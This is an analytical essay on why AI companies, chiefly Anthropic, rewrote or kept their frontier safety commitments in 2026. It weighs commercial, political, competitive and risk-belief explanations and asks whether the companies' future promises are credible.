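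OpenAI may also have had a legal motive. Musk's lawsuit over its founding promises was three weeks from a verdict, and lawyers were unlikely to encourage the company to write down another promise to give up its business. Nobody has produced evidence that the lawsuit affected the wording.

### Money, politics and beliefs about danger

In January 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise more than $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion and that OpenAI was seeking at least $50 billion. Either company would find it awkward to tell such large investors that it might stop building better models or start working for a competitor.

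If commercial pressure explains the rewrites, companies should be keeping promises that cost them little money and dropping those that cost a lot. Anthropic's record only partly fits this explanation. It dropped the promise that could have cost it the most, but it kept its biological safeguards even though competitors use them as a selling point against it.

Investors didn't punish a delay in November, though we would expect them to if narrow leads explain why the plans were rewritten. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei announced in an essay that the company would delay its next model by six weeks. After the announcement, they rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, as Parekh notes, citing Reuters. Investors may have liked something else in the essay, and they might react differently to an open-ended pause. Still, a company that avoids short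 delays for fear of its shareholders may be overestimating how badly they would react.

The simpler but weaker of the two political explanations is that Anthropic loosened its policy to please Washington. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* pointed out that Amodei was about to meet defence officials to discuss how they could use Claude. But Anthropic refused the government's terms that same month, which a company trying to please Washington would probably not have done.

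In the better version, Anthropic had expected governments to turn its promises into rules for everyone, and when they didn't, it had obligations that its competitors didn't share. If that is right, we would expect companies to promise more as regulation becomes more likely. Amodei did propose his five principles for a law a few weeks after the Democrats won control of Congress. But he had already called for slower progress in September, when the election result was uncertain, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

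Changed beliefs about danger don't explain the February rewrite, because Anthropic had become less confident that its models were safe. Changed beliefs explain the rest of the year much better. In late July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously.

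OpenAI's leaders had sounded much more relaxed in April. The accidents of the summer can explain the change of tone, but a wider lead can't, because nothing suggests that the leading companies had moved further apart since then.

### Were the promises unworkable from the start?

Some of the problems with Anthropic's policy were there from the beginning. When METR first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, provided they openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. In the policy's first year, Anthropic fell short in small ways on the easy parts. It reported afterward that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that other rounds had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

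Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the very tight race of the winter of 2025–26 can't have given him the idea. He thinks Anthropic was wrong to rely on specific commitments and should set itself ambitious goals instead. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it might then have to pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications for the rewrite. The problem would exist even without close rivals, but it gets worse as rivals catch up, because an admission would then do the company more harm.

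Anthropic evidently doesn't think the old standard was entirely unworkable, though, because in Appendix A it promises to hold itself to something similar if it has a clear lead. That condition in the new rule is the best evidence that the closeness of its competitors mattered to the company.

### What Anthropic did with a lead

The explanations predict different behavior from a company that gets ahead. If close rivals were the main obstacle, the company should restore its promise to pause, or at least start behaving as though it had. If the promise was unworkable, the company should keep the looser policy whatever its position. If beliefs about danger matter most, the company should slow down when AI looks more dangerous, whether ahead or behind.

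By November 2026 Anthropic led at least one public ranking. It delayed its next model and adopted a short waiting period before using new models for AI research, but it didn't restore the promise to pause. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

This is a weak test of whether close rivals explain the rewritten plans, because Anthropic's lead was probably short, and nobody had shown that it was more than a month or two. A fair test would need a company that was clearly more than half a year ahead. If that company still refused to pause for safety work, close rivals would seem to be an excuse for rewriting the plans rather than the reason.

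OpenAI's behaviour in August is more informative. It paused work on Astra because its own framework required this, although Anthropic was close enough to benefit. OpenAI therefore kept a promise about a danger threshold in a race about as tight as the one in which Anthropic abandoned its promise. The difference may be that OpenAI knew roughly what it had to build and could do much of it in weeks, while Anthropic's higher thresholds called for security that nobody yet knows how to provide. A narrow lead seems to rule out promises to pause for an unknown length of time, but not promises to pause while engineers finish a definite job.

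If competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should also be pressing hard for rules that bind its competitors. Early in 2026, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Amodei's proposals in November went much further, but the draft bill the company had been circulating shortly before was weaker.

Anthropic had too much to lose from an open-ended pause because its rivals were close, and as it neared the thresholds, it had to decide whether it would really accept one. There is very little evidence that a narrow lead influenced OpenAI's omission.

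### Should anyone believe the next promise?

Many of Anthropic's early supporters took the rewrite as a breach of trust. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. The damage could spread, because 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count.

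Anthropic's defenders answer that the company always said its policy would change. According to City AM, a spokesperson said the pace of AI had required the company to "rapidly iterate and improve" the policy. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons, but think it will regain trust only if it follows through on the new policy.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a sincere company would have done. Suppose that somebody thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was the kind of company that keeps costly promises. If an insincere company was certain to rewrite the policy and a sincere one would have done so half the time, the rewrite should lower that estimate to

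(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%.

If any sensible company would have rewritten the plan, the estimate should stay at 50%. Defenders hold a view close to this. Critics think a sincere company would have kept a narrower promise, or at least been clearer about the exceptions from the start.

The critics are right about the exceptions. When Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, it published a long list of the most notable changes to the policy. The list, reproduced in the Anthropic policy of February 2026, includes details such as how often to run tests but leaves out the wider exception. That omission should probably reduce trust in Anthropic more than the open rewrite 16 months later.

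Anthropic has since met several of its new, non-binding goals. By April 2026 it had started its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It also aimed to find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic judged the results itself, and none of these goals required it to stop training a model. Meeting them is good evidence that Anthropic does the safety work it announces, but weak evidence that it would give up a lead.

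The rewrite was also supposed to make Anthropic more candid, and so far the results are mixed. In its November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A similar admission could have obliged it to pause under the old policy. But METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's research had sped up.

Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike Appendix A, this promise has no exception for competitors. It also has no test, so nobody outside the company can tell when it should apply.

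Anthropic can still change its written policy at short notice. Under the February version, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect. Outsiders could therefore be unaware that Anthropic had dropped a commitment until the day they needed it. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice before loosening a commitment, it would have to keep that commitment for those six months, even with a rival two months behind.
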